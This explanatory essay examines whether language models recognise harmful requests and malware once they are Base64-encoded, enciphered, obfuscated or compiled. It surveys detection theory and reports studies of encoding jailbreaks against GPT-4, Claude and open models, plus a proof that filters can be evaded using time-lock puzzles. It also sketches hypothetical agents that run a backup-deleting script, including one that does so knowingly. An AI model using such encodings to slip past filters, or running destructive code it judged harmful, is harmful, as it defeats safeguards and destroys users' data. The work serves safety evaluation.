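# Whether language models can detect harmful content in compiled, obfuscated or encoded inputs

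## From a readable request to a file that runs

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in large amounts of writing and code, then train it further to follow instructions. The later training usually teaches the model to refuse some requests. A commercial chat model, for example, will normally decline a plain-English request for working malware. But a user can also paste in malware as a string of scrambled-looking characters or upload it as a compiled program. The model may also be running as an agent, which can call tools such as a command shell and act on the results, and a user can tell it to install whatever is in a folder. A model that would refuse the English request may not recognize the same malware when it arrives in one of these ways.

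An artifact is a file or string that someone gives to a model or agent and that a computer can decode, load or run. A plaintext request is written in ordinary readable language. Experimenters use it as the baseline, comparing how often a model refuses the plaintext request with how often it refuses the disguised version.

### One greeting in five forms

A harmless request to a computer might read, in English, "Show the word hello on the screen." Anyone can understand this, but no computer can run it as it stands, and it doesn't specify details such as whether a new line comes after the word. In the programming language Python, the request becomes `print("hello")`, which specifies those details and is still easy to read. In a longer program, the reader would also have the programmer's comments (notes that the computer ignores), the names the programmer chose, and the division of the code into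 functions and files.

In Base64 the same line becomes `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=`. Base64 writes any data using 64 ordinary characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the method as an internet standard, and it is simple enough to do by hand. A computer stores each character of the line as eight bits. Base64 takes three characters at a time, which make 24 bits, and splits them into four groups of six. It reads each group as a number from 0 to 63 and looks the number up in a fixed alphabet. The letters "pri" give 28, 7, 9 and 41, which become c, H, J and p. The Python line has 14 characters, so the last set of three is one short, and an equals sign fills the gap.

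A person can't read the encoded line at a glance, but decoding it returns the same 14 characters, and in a longer program it would return the comments and names too. The encoding also hides word boundaries. On its own, "hello" encodes to `aGVsbG8=`, but that string doesn't appear in the encoded line, because Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters and the word starts at a different position within a group there. Josefsson warns that Base64 hides information only from the eye and gives no real confidentiality. People have leaked passwords by posting logs in which the passwords were only encoded.

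Before Python runs a program, it compiles the source into bytecode, which is a list of instructions for a software interpreter instead of a processor. For the greeting, the instructions are to fetch `print`, fetch the constant "hello", call the function on the constant and discard the result. On disk they are a short run of mostly unprintable bytes, and a disassembler lists the instructions by name. The instructions depend on the version of Python. The Python documentation's *dis* page does not guarantee that they will stay the same between releases, and its example fetches a variable with `LOAD_FAST`, while the newer listing in Real Python's *dis* has `LOAD_FAST_BORROW`.

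Compiling to bytecode drops the comments and layout, but Chen, Xie and Li (2026), in *Beyond Source*, list what a Python code object keeps alongside its instructions, including constants, names, details of local variables and line positions. Bytecode matters in practice, they explain, because Python can load and run it without the source. On PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, they found 28,193 bytecode files whose own package lacked the matching source. They do not suggest that the files are malicious. Among those for recent Python versions, roughly two-thirds were leftover caches and one-third were compiled modules of the kind developers ship when they deliberately leave out the source.

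Python normally compiles only to bytecode, while languages such as C compile to machine code, the instructions that a processor runs directly. The last form of the greeting therefore needs a small C program that does the same job. *ECE 498* (Weaver, 2012) shows the main function of one, which has nine instructions in 28 bytes and begins `55 89 e5`. Most of the instructions are housekeeping, but one passes along the address of the text and the next calls a library function that displays it. The text is stored elsewhere in the file and is still readable. In course notes from Dartmouth, it appears as `48 65 6c 6c 6f 00`, the character codes for "Hello" followed by a zero.

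A compiler preserves a program's behaviour but can change nearly everything else. In a teaching example from the U.S. Naval Academy, the programmer wrote `printf` and the compiled program calls `puts`, a simpler function with the same visible result. Larger programs change far more. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how compilers copy one function's body into another, write loops out as repeated blocks and reorder instructions to make programs run faster. A compiled program is called a binary. A binary is "stripped" when someone has removed the function and variable names that the compiler left in it.

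### Encoding, cipher, obfuscation, compilation, packing

Base64 is an encoding, a reversible rewriting that needs no secret key. A cipher follows a rule or key that the reader must know or work out. Shifting every letter of `print("hello")` 13 places along the alphabet gives `cevag("uryyb")`, which a patient reader can crack. In practice, nobody can crack modern encryption without the key. An encoded or enciphered program can't run until other code turns it back, and that code must already be in a form the computer can execute.

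Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing what it does, and the result can run as is. An obfuscated program that prints "hello" might build the word from the character codes 104, 101, 108, 108 and 111, store it in a variable with a meaningless name, and surround the one useful step with others that do nothing. Software companies also obfuscate their products to protect them from copying, so an obfuscated file is not in itself evidence of malice. Compilation also makes code hard to read, but only as a side effect.

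Packing compresses or encrypts a finished executable. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, explains that most packed files unpack themselves in memory when they start. The file on disk no longer matches a virus scanner's stored signature, but the program that runs in memory is unchanged. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Sandworm group packed a copy of the hacking tool Mimikatz with UPX, a common packer. The same entry describes virtual machine protection, a related but more laborious technique, which translates the program into a private instruction format that only its own interpreter can run.

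### Reading a program without its source

Static analysis examines a program without running it, while dynamic analysis runs it in isolation and records what it does. Dartmouth's *C compilation environment*, a further set of course notes, shows the difference on a program that prints "Hello" eleven times. In static analysis, the call to `puts` leads only to a placeholder, because the code of `puts` is in a system library that the computer loads at run time. The instructor then uses a debugger, which can pause a running program, to read the placeholder's target. It leads back to the loader before the first greeting and holds the address of the real `puts` afterwards. He also changes the H to a J in the memory of the running process, and the program prints "Jello" eleven times although the file still contains "Hello". Dynamic analysis also misses things, because it records what a program did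 on one run, and a program that waits for a certain date or command may do nothing of interest during that run.

Analysts rarely read raw bytes. A disassembler turns machine code into assembly language, one line per instruction, which is a nearly mechanical step. A decompiler attempts the harder step of turning machine code back into approximate source code, called pseudocode. It can rebuild conditions, loops and function calls, but it cannot restore comments or names that are no longer in the file, so it generates labels instead. Grabowski and colleagues print output from Ghidra, a free decompiler created by the US National Security Agency, and it is full of names like `FUN_00130550` and `bVar49`. Calls to shared libraries usually keep their real names because the loader uses them to find the functions, and analysts who have no other clues often start with those calls.

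Python bytecode, which retains names, is much easier to decompile. Chen and colleagues ran a selection of tools over 204,904 files from recent Python versions. For all but three files, at least one tool produced source, but the study did not verify that the source behaves like the original bytecode.

### Refusal, and how far it spreads

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to provide what the user asked for. Developers teach models to refuse largely by example. They pair many harmful requests with the responses they want, then adjust the model until it responds that way to new requests of a similar kind. This training doesn't give the model a fixed test for harm, and most of the examples are readable sentences, so researchers have to measure how far refusal extends to other kinds of input.

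The earlier training on general text covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training. Web pages and code repositories contain many Base64 strings, assembly listings and programs in odd styles, so a model may learn to decode Base64 from them even if its safety training includes no harmful requests in Base64. In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues named the kind of failure that results from this gap "mismatched generalization". The encoded text also gives the model little help in recognizing a harmful request, because models process text as tokens, fragments a few characters long, and the tokens of `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=` have almost nothing in common with those of the English sentence.

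Refusal may still work on other forms of a request. If the encoded string and the plain sentence lead to similar internal states, a refusal learned on one may well carry over to the other. A model that writes out the decoded text before it answers also has a readable request in its context again.

### Understand, judge, act

A model can let a harmful artifact through because it fails to determine what the artifact does, because it doesn't classify that behaviour as harmful, or because it doesn't act on that classification.

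Suppose an agent is installing a project that contains a Base64 string, which decodes to a script that deletes the company's backups. The agent decodes the string incorrectly, mistakes the script for one that clears temporary files, and runs it. It would have recognized the plain script as dangerous and stopped, so its only failure was in understanding what the script did.

Another agent decodes the string correctly and reports that the script deletes the backup folder, but it misjudges this as ordinary tidying before an installation and runs the script. Something similar happened in tests by Grabowski and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 found a planted command-execution routine in a network server and judged it to be part of normal operation.

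A third agent decodes the string and correctly writes that deleting the backups would be destructive, but runs the script anyway because its instructions were to finish the installation.

The script runs and the backups are lost in all three cases, so a test that records only whether the script ran gives the same result for each. The cases need largely different remedies. A decompiler may help the agent that misread the string, but it wouldn't help the one that had correctly identified what it was running.

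A harmless response can also mislead experimenters. Suppose a model receives a harmful request in an unfamiliar cipher and replies with a confused remark about cooking. A careless scorer will count the reply as safe, but it is a comprehension failure, meaning a response that is harmless only because the model did not understand the input. A more capable model might decode the same request and comply. To avoid this scoring mistake, experimenters can put harmless questions in the same cipher and check that the model answers them.

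### Counting hits and false alarms

Many experiments give the model the narrower task of flagging the harmful artifacts in a set. Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 files.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful artifacts that the model flags (for example, 80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of clean artifacts that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%). The detection rate means little on its own, since a model that flags every artifact scores 100%.

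Precision depends on how common harmful files are. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share of all files that are harmful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Harmful files tend to be much rarer in real collections of software than in benchmarks. If the same detector scanned 100,000 files, of which 100 were harmful, it would still catch 80, but it would also flag 5% of the 99,900 clean files. Those 4,995 false alarms would reduce precision to about 1.6%, so someone would have to check more than 60 files for each harmful one found. This is why Grabowski and colleagues want practical malware detectors to have a false positive rate below 0.001%. A rate of 0.001% would produce about one false alarm in the same collection.

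Some detectors return a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cut-off. Researchers often report the AUROC for these detectors, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is commonly used for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer). It does not change with the share of harmful files, so when harmful files are rare, most of the files flagged by a probe with an excellent AUROC can still be harmless.

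## What theory says about judging a program before it runs

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen, a doctoral student studying computer viruses, showed that no malware detector can catch every harmful program without ever flagging a clean one.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, uses "virus" to mean a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. He supposes that someone has written a perfect detector, which correctly reports whether any given program is a virus. He then sketches a program that runs this detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector reports. If the report is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the report is "not a virus", the program infects another file, so it is a virus. Either report is wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

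Hardly anyone would write such a program except to make this point, but every detector fails on infinitely many programs. If a detector failed on only finitely many, adding a list of those programs with the right answers would make it perfect, which is impossible.

### Rice's theorem

Cohen's argument is about infection, but Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does, which computer scientists call a semantic property. Deleting files on some input is a semantic property, but containing the word *delete* is not, because two programs can behave identically when only one of them contains the word. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide a semantic property correctly for all programs, unless every program has the property or none does.

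The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. His reasoning resembles Cohen's. If such an algorithm existed, a program could run it on itself, then loop forever if the answer was "finishes" and stop if the answer was "never finishes".

Now suppose that someone has an algorithm that decides whether a program deletes files. Choose any program K that does delete files. To find out whether some program P finishes on an input x, build a new program Q with two steps:

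1. Run P on x in a sealed simulation, so that nothing P does affects the real computer.
2. If that run finishes, do whatever K does.

If P finishes, Q behaves exactly like K and deletes files. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step and deletes nothing. The algorithm's answer about Q would therefore determine whether P finishes, for any P and any x. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this, so an algorithm that always correctly decides whether a program deletes files can't exist. The same proof works for any semantic property that K has and an endless loop lacks. If the endless loop has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.

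In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans applies this construction to viruses and explains why it needs the simulation. If P were itself a virus, Q could infect files even if P never finished. He therefore redirects P's changes to a temporary copy of the file system, which the computer then discards.

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that takes any program, always finishes and always judges correctly whether the program's behavior is harmful. A language model is an algorithm too, so better training won't exempt it. But the theorem applies to commented Python as much as to a stripped binary, so it can't explain why a model would recognize malware in source code and miss the same malware once it is compiled.

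The theorem also requires an exact definition of harm, which is hard to supply. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or a trade-off the owner knowingly accepted. Cohen's definition of a virus covers a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. It also covers a utility, described in *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), that asks the user's permission, compresses a program to save disk space and attaches itself to that program. Even with a perfect virus detector, someone would still have to judge whether these programs were harmful.

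### What a detector can still do

Cohen thought that for any particular virus, some detector could catch it. His example virus marks infected files with the line 1234567, so a scanner can look for that line, until an attacker changes it to 123456. Later theory showed that undetectable viruses exist, a result that 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists alongside Cohen's. Such a virus rewrites itself as it spreads, and for any given detector, one of its forms can contain that detector and do the opposite of what it reports. No error-free detector therefore exists even for this one virus.

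These worst-case results show that every detector makes mistakes on some programs. They don't give an error rate for the programs people actually write, and a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Cohen himself proposed accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses.

A detector can also avoid mistakes by answering "unknown". For example, it could certify a program as unable to change files only if the program has no means of writing to them, and answer "unknown" about all others. Such a detector is never wrong, though it may be unhelpful. Its developers can add rules to reduce the number of unknowns, and Rice's theorem implies only that they can't eliminate them all. An agent that gets the answer "unknown" still has to decide whether to run the file.

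Another option is to ask a narrower question, such as whether a program deletes a file within its first million steps on a particular input. Anyone can answer that by running the program in isolation for a million steps and watching. The answer doesn't cover other inputs or later steps, and as Evans points out about halting, some program will always finish at step 1,000,001. In principle, the question can be answered without a step limit on a real computer, because its memory is finite. A program that runs long enough without finishing must return to an earlier state, and it will then repeat itself forever. But nobody could wait for that test to finish, because even Evans's example of a very small computer, with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible memory states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

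Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about watching a program as it runs, but they have different tasks in mind. Cohen argues that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable too, while Evans sees no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors couldn't be perfect. A monitor that blocks every attempt to write to the backup folder can enforce its rule without error, because it doesn't have to predict anything. But a compiler has to write programs, and a monitor that allows this must determine whether each program the compiler writes carries an infection. That requires reading the program, which brings back the undecidable problem of judging a program before it runs. Evans also acknowledges that the hard part is defining the forbidden behaviour without blocking useful programs.

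### Can obfuscation hide everything?

Rice's theorem does not cover how much work it takes to read a program. Cryptographers who study obfuscation ask what a reader with limited computing time can learn from a program's code.

The most demanding standard is "virtual black-box" obfuscation. The obfuscated program must behave like the original without being vastly larger or slower, and its code must reveal nothing that a reader couldn't learn by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

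Their proof starts with two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply. Program C returns the reply if its input is the password, and returns zero otherwise. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never find the password, so to them C looks like a program that always returns zero. Program T takes another program as its input, runs it on the password and reports whether it returned the secret reply. Anyone who has the code of C can give it to T, which will report "yes", whereas T would report "no" for a program that always returns zero. Obfuscating C can't prevent this, because the obfuscated version must still return the secret reply when given the password. The full proof combines C and T into one program that no obfuscator can protect.

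This rules out a universal obfuscator, but it doesn't give analysts a method for reading obfuscated malware. Some programs could still hide particular facts very well. For example, a login program that stores only a one-way hash of the password (a scrambled value that nobody knows how to reverse) can check a password without revealing it to someone who reads the code.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. For example, one might add the numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop, while the other uses a formula. If one of the two is obfuscated, nobody with a feasible amount of computing time should be able to tell which one it was.

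For years nobody knew whether indistinguishability obfuscation was possible under assumptions that most cryptographers trusted. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to construct it for all circuits of polynomial size (roughly, computations with a fixed and manageable number of steps). They assume that four mathematical problems are very hard. Two involve solving linear equations that contain random errors, a third concerns a type of algebraic group used in cryptography, and the last is distinguishing the output of a very simple random-number generator from true randomness. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) on his blog Schneier on Security, welcomed the result and considered the assumptions realistic, but objected to the breathless press coverage. The construction remains impractical.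 In June 2026 Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reported that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considered the running time still "literally galactic".

Even a fast version would not make all malware undetectable, because the guarantee covers only programs with identical behaviour. A program that deletes backups doesn't behave like one that copies them, so an analyst may still tell them apart by running them, unless the deletion depends on an input that the analyst never tries. The obfuscators that malware authors use today have no comparable proof, so only experiments can show how well they work.

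### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Companies including Meta and Microsoft offer filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. A filter is usually much cheaper to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter of this kind can catch every harmful prompt. They make four main assumptions:

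- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its developers can send the model prompts while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- The filter must accept nearly all ordinary prompts, and these are highly varied.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long series of steps, even with many computers working in parallel.

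The proof uses a puzzle that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996. Its creator multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, picks a number r and publishes n and r. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after squaring r over and over, t times, and dividing by n. The creator has a shortcut, because knowing p and q allows them to replace the huge exponent 2<sup>t</sup> with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, someone without the shortcut squares ten times and gets 16. The creator divides 1,024 by 60, which leaves 4, and computes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody knows how to recover them from n in a reasonable time.

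An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Until someone solves the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A filter could reject prompts full of random characters, so the attacker also has to hide the bits in ordinary language. A program that generates text chooses randomly between possible next words. The attacker uses the bits to make these choices, and because the bits look random, the prompt looks like any other prompt the program might have written. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and if it could identify these prompts without solving it, that would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

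It is less clear how much faster the filter must be. For a puzzle of t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t<sup>ε</sup> steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, then for a puzzle of a trillion steps the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions that don't need this difference in speed. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual standard for feasible computation) can recognize the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. In another theorem, about filters that check the model's output, they construct both the model and the measure of harm so that recognizing a harmful answer requires solving a puzzle.

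The paper acknowledges that the model in its main theorem is contrived, but cites the 2016 attack on Ethereum, in which someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. The attack is a reason to take contrived weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models have this one. Nobody has trained a normal chat model to extract hidden bits from the wording of a prompt and then square a number billions of times. The paper's broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, therefore goes further than the theorem, which proves only that such models can exist.

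The theorem also has little bearing on simple encodings. Decoding Base64 takes almost no computing time, so a filter can decode a string first and then classify the result. If a filter misses a harmful request in Base64, it had enough computing time to decode the request but lacked the ability, which its developers can add.

### Refusing whatever cannot be read

Refusing unreadable prompts wouldn't help against the construction by Ball and colleagues, because its harmful prompts read like all the others. Most disguised artifacts are easier to spot. A stripped binary is recognizable as a binary even if nobody can tell what it does, so a scanner or agent can always refuse to run a binary it can't interpret, whatever Rice's theorem implies about understanding the file.

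The rule's drawback is false positives. If a tenth of the 99,900 clean files in the earlier scanning example were unreadable, the rule would reject 9,990 harmless files. On PyPI, the wrongly rejected files would include the Python bytecode files that Chen and colleagues found without matching source, as well as obfuscated commercial software. The rule would still let through readable malware that the detector misjudged.

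The rule also depends on the model detecting that a file is unreadable. If a model decodes a string incorrectly but with high confidence, the rule gives it no reason to refuse. Basing the rule on the file's form, for example by refusing all compiled programs without matching source, is safer than relying on the model's assessment of whether it interpreted the file correctly.

Cohen concluded in 1987 that isolation was the only provably safe policy, because a virus can't enter a computer that accepts nothing from outside. He also considered isolation unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. A compromise is to divide a system into sealed compartments, so that an infection in one cannot reach the rest. An agent could run an unreadable program in such a compartment, with no access to the company's backups. But Cohen also observed that any data can act as a program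 if something interprets it as one. If the agent copies the program's output to the main system and something there runs it, the compartment no longer protects the backups.

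## Experiments with encoded requests

Researchers have to measure error rates for the models people use, because theory doesn't provide them. Most experiments comparing plaintext and encoded inputs use chat requests, such as asking for help breaking into a computer. These requests are only a line or two long, and any harm comes from the model's reply.

### Base64 in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They read every reply and labelled it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The "unclear" label included replies in which the model had misunderstood the request.

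Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 32 harmful requests. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. When the researchers encoded the requests in Base64 and asked for the answers in Base64 too, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude 38%.

Their explanation is mismatched generalization, the gap described earlier between what a model learns to read and what its safety training covers. They couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they inferred from the models' behaviour that the safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64.

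The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the explanation. On the same Base64 test it answered only 3% of the requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear, and it also failed when the Base64 request was harmless. The attack didn't work because the model was too weak to follow Base64 requests reliably. Wei and colleagues expected other encodings to become effective attacks as models improved. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, but they thought its successor might.

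Encoding the request had little effect unless the answer was encoded as well. GPT-4 answered 9% of requests and Claude none when only the request was in Base64, and they answered 6% and 3% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model's own half-written answer helps it to refuse because it can read the harmful words there, and that encoding the answer removes this help. A user who asks a model to check an encoded file normally wants a readable answer, so the 34% and 38% probably overstate the risk in that situation, at least for the models of 2023.

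Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger model learns to read more kinds of input and safety training has to cover all of them. Their goal was "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Later models

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, measured how often four later models decoded a harmful request and how often they gave a harmful reply. They used 50 requests, each with an added sentence encouraging the model to comply. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged whether each reply was safe.

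| Model | Harmful replies, plain text | Harmful replies, Base64 | Correctly decoded Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 44% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 16% | 0% |

GPT-4o decoded every request but gave few harmful replies. Handa and colleagues believe that developers have added common encodings to their safety training. They have no direct evidence, but Base64 attacks had worked much better in earlier studies. Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave far more harmful replies to encoded requests than to plain ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered harmful requests in plain English almost as often as encoded ones.

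Without the last column, Llama 3.1 8B would look much safer in Base64 than in English, but it couldn't decode any of the Base64 requests. Even so, 16% of its replies were marked harmful, which is odd. Handa and colleagues noticed that models sometimes work out what a request means from fragments, which may explain the result, or the judge may have marked some unrelated replies as unsafe. They also found that some less familiar ciphers produced harmful replies from GPT-4o more often than Base64 did, so any extra safety training on common encodings hadn't fully carried over to others.

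*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of Base64-encoded requests on two open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. About a fifth of their replies to 150 harmful requests scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers said the attack had limited effectiveness. They left out Llama 3.1 8B because it couldn't decode Base64, and they reported no ROT13 results because none of their models could decode it.

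### Why a refusal rate misleads

A model can refuse an encoded request without understanding it. In a 2023 test that encoded only the request, Wei and colleagues counted 53% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies as refusals, although the model could not follow even harmless instructions in Base64. The refusal rate alone therefore does not show how often the model recognized harm.

The remedy in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) is to send harmless requests in the same encoding. The researchers pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes, so that a model can't separate them by topic alone. They then take the difference between the two refusal rates,

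$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{benign}},$$

and compare its value for plain and encoded text. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in plain English, so that Δ is 90 points. In some encoding it refuses 98% of both, and Δ is zero. An experimenter who sent only harmful requests would see refusals rise from 95% to 98% and conclude that the encoding had made the model slightly safer. In fact the model has completely stopped telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

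The same paper points out a flaw in the usual comparison between plain and encoded text. Only the encoded version normally comes with instructions that announce the encoding and ask the model to work with it, and these instructions could change the model's behaviour by themselves. The experiment therefore includes a third version, which puts the plain request inside the same instructions. If refusals change there too, the encoding isn't the cause.

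A refusal may also come from a separate filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers: a classifier that stops a request before or during generation, the model's own refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. On 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the provider's classifier blocked 18.6% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The six tested models' own refusal rates ranged from 70.1% to 95.9%. These figures are for readable requests, so they can serve only as a baseline, but they show that a test of encoded requests on a current model should record each layer separately. If the classifier couldn't decode Base64, more encoded requests would reach the model, and the total refusal rate could fall even if the model's own refusal rate stayed the same.

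### Four kinds of reply

In October 2026 Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, replaced the choice between refusal and compliance with four labels:

- Harmful compliance means that the model understood the request and gave usable help.
- A safe response means that it understood and gave none.
- A comprehension failure means that it misread the request or answered a different one.
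- An indeterminate reply is empty, garbled or too incomplete to classify.

One experiment used 300 harmful requests, written with the help of a language model, and put each into seven forms. These were plain English, text with added emojis, text with Cyrillic lookalike letters, text with digits in place of letters (leetspeak), Base64, text with invisible characters, and a combination of several of these changes. Five small open-weight models each received all 2,100 prompts. A much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, labelled most of the 10,500 replies, and a simple rule labelled short refusals as safe.

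| Model | Harmful compliance, plain | Harmful compliance, Base64 | Comprehension failure, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 0% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 0% | 96.7% |

Mistral 7B helped with nearly every harmful request in plain English and with none in Base64. Counting only harmful answers would therefore give it a perfect safety score on Base64. Across all five models, 343 plain-English requests led to harmful compliance. Maddula found that the same requests in Base64 led to 299 comprehension failures, 34 safe responses and 10 indeterminate replies.

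Forms that the models could still read reduced harmful compliance much less. It was 20.3% with emojis and 17.2% with invisible characters, against 22.9% for plain English, and comprehension failures stayed below 1% for both forms. With leetspeak, comprehension failures rose to 36.5% and harmful compliance fell to 2.4%. The two Gemma models were an exception, as their harmful compliance fell sharply with emojis and with invisible characters even though they understood every request. Those two forms also reworded the request as a question, so the emojis and invisible characters may not have caused the drop.

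Some of the comprehension failures looked like successes because the model claimed to have decoded the Base64 text, then answered an unrelated, harmless question. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to a request about attacking a database, instructions for folding a paper aeroplane in response to one about cracking Wi-Fi, and the opening lines of *Hamlet* in response to one about ransomware. Gemma 3 4B gave plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party in response to a request about manufacturing chemicals.

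Models may decode partly by guessing likely words. When Handa and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmless encoded text, both did noticeably worse if the original was random characters instead of English. A weak model that recovers almost nothing from the string may produce a plausible sentence and treat it as the decoded request. A user who asked such a model to check an encoded file could get a clear, confident description of something that isn't in the file.

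The safe responses also need careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses to about 73% of the Base64 requests, but Handa and colleagues found that this model decoded none of theirs, and the researchers who tested Qwen2.5 excluded it for the same reason. Many of its safe responses were probably refusals of text it couldn't read. Maddula acknowledges that a short refusal doesn't show whether the model recovered the request's meaning. Finding out would require a separate decoding test or a probe on the model's activations.

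Maddula reports several other limits. He sent no harmless requests, so nobody can calculate Δ from his results. He ran compressed versions of the models, which may have decoded less well than the originals, and asked three of them to keep their replies under 75 words. A human annotator who checked 29 comprehension-failure labels from the leetspeak, Base64 and combined forms agreed with 19 and considered six of the others safe responses, so the failure rates may be somewhat too high. Maddula left a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, out of the main results because a generation setting caused it to return nothing for any of the 300 Base64 requests. Counting only harmful answers would have made that model look perfectly safe on those requests too.

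### Testing decryption by itself

Another approach is to ask the model only to decode the text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, gave five models encrypted text along with a list of possible encryption methods and an example of each. Some texts were harmless, some were harmful instructions, and some contained the openings of harmful answers, such as a sentence agreeing to explain how to make a bomb. The researchers could score the replies without judging how harmful they were, because each text had one exact correct decoding.

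They treat the second and third groups differently. They consider it overcautious for a model to refuse to decode a harmful instruction, since decoding only repeats what the user has already written and does no harm in itself. But decoding a harmful answer makes the model write harmful text, so they want it to refuse.

For each group they calculate a difference score,

$$\Delta = \text{score on benign text} - \text{score on harmful text}.$$

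A large positive difference means that the model decodes harmful text less often than harmless text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 71% of the harmless texts and 46% of the harmful instructions, averaged over four simple ciphers, so its difference was 0.71 − 0.46 = 0.25. It recovered 51% of the harmful answers, for a difference of 0.20. GPT-4o's differences were only 0.06 for instructions and 0.01 for answers, so it decoded harmful text almost as often as harmless text.

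The average across the four methods understates Claude's difference between harmless and harmful texts. Claude decoded almost nothing of either kind in Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a group of As and Bs. On the other three methods, it decoded about 95% of harmless texts and 61% of harmful ones, a difference of 0.34. A difference near zero can also mean that a model can't decode the texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a difference of zero because it recovered about 1% of the texts in both groups.

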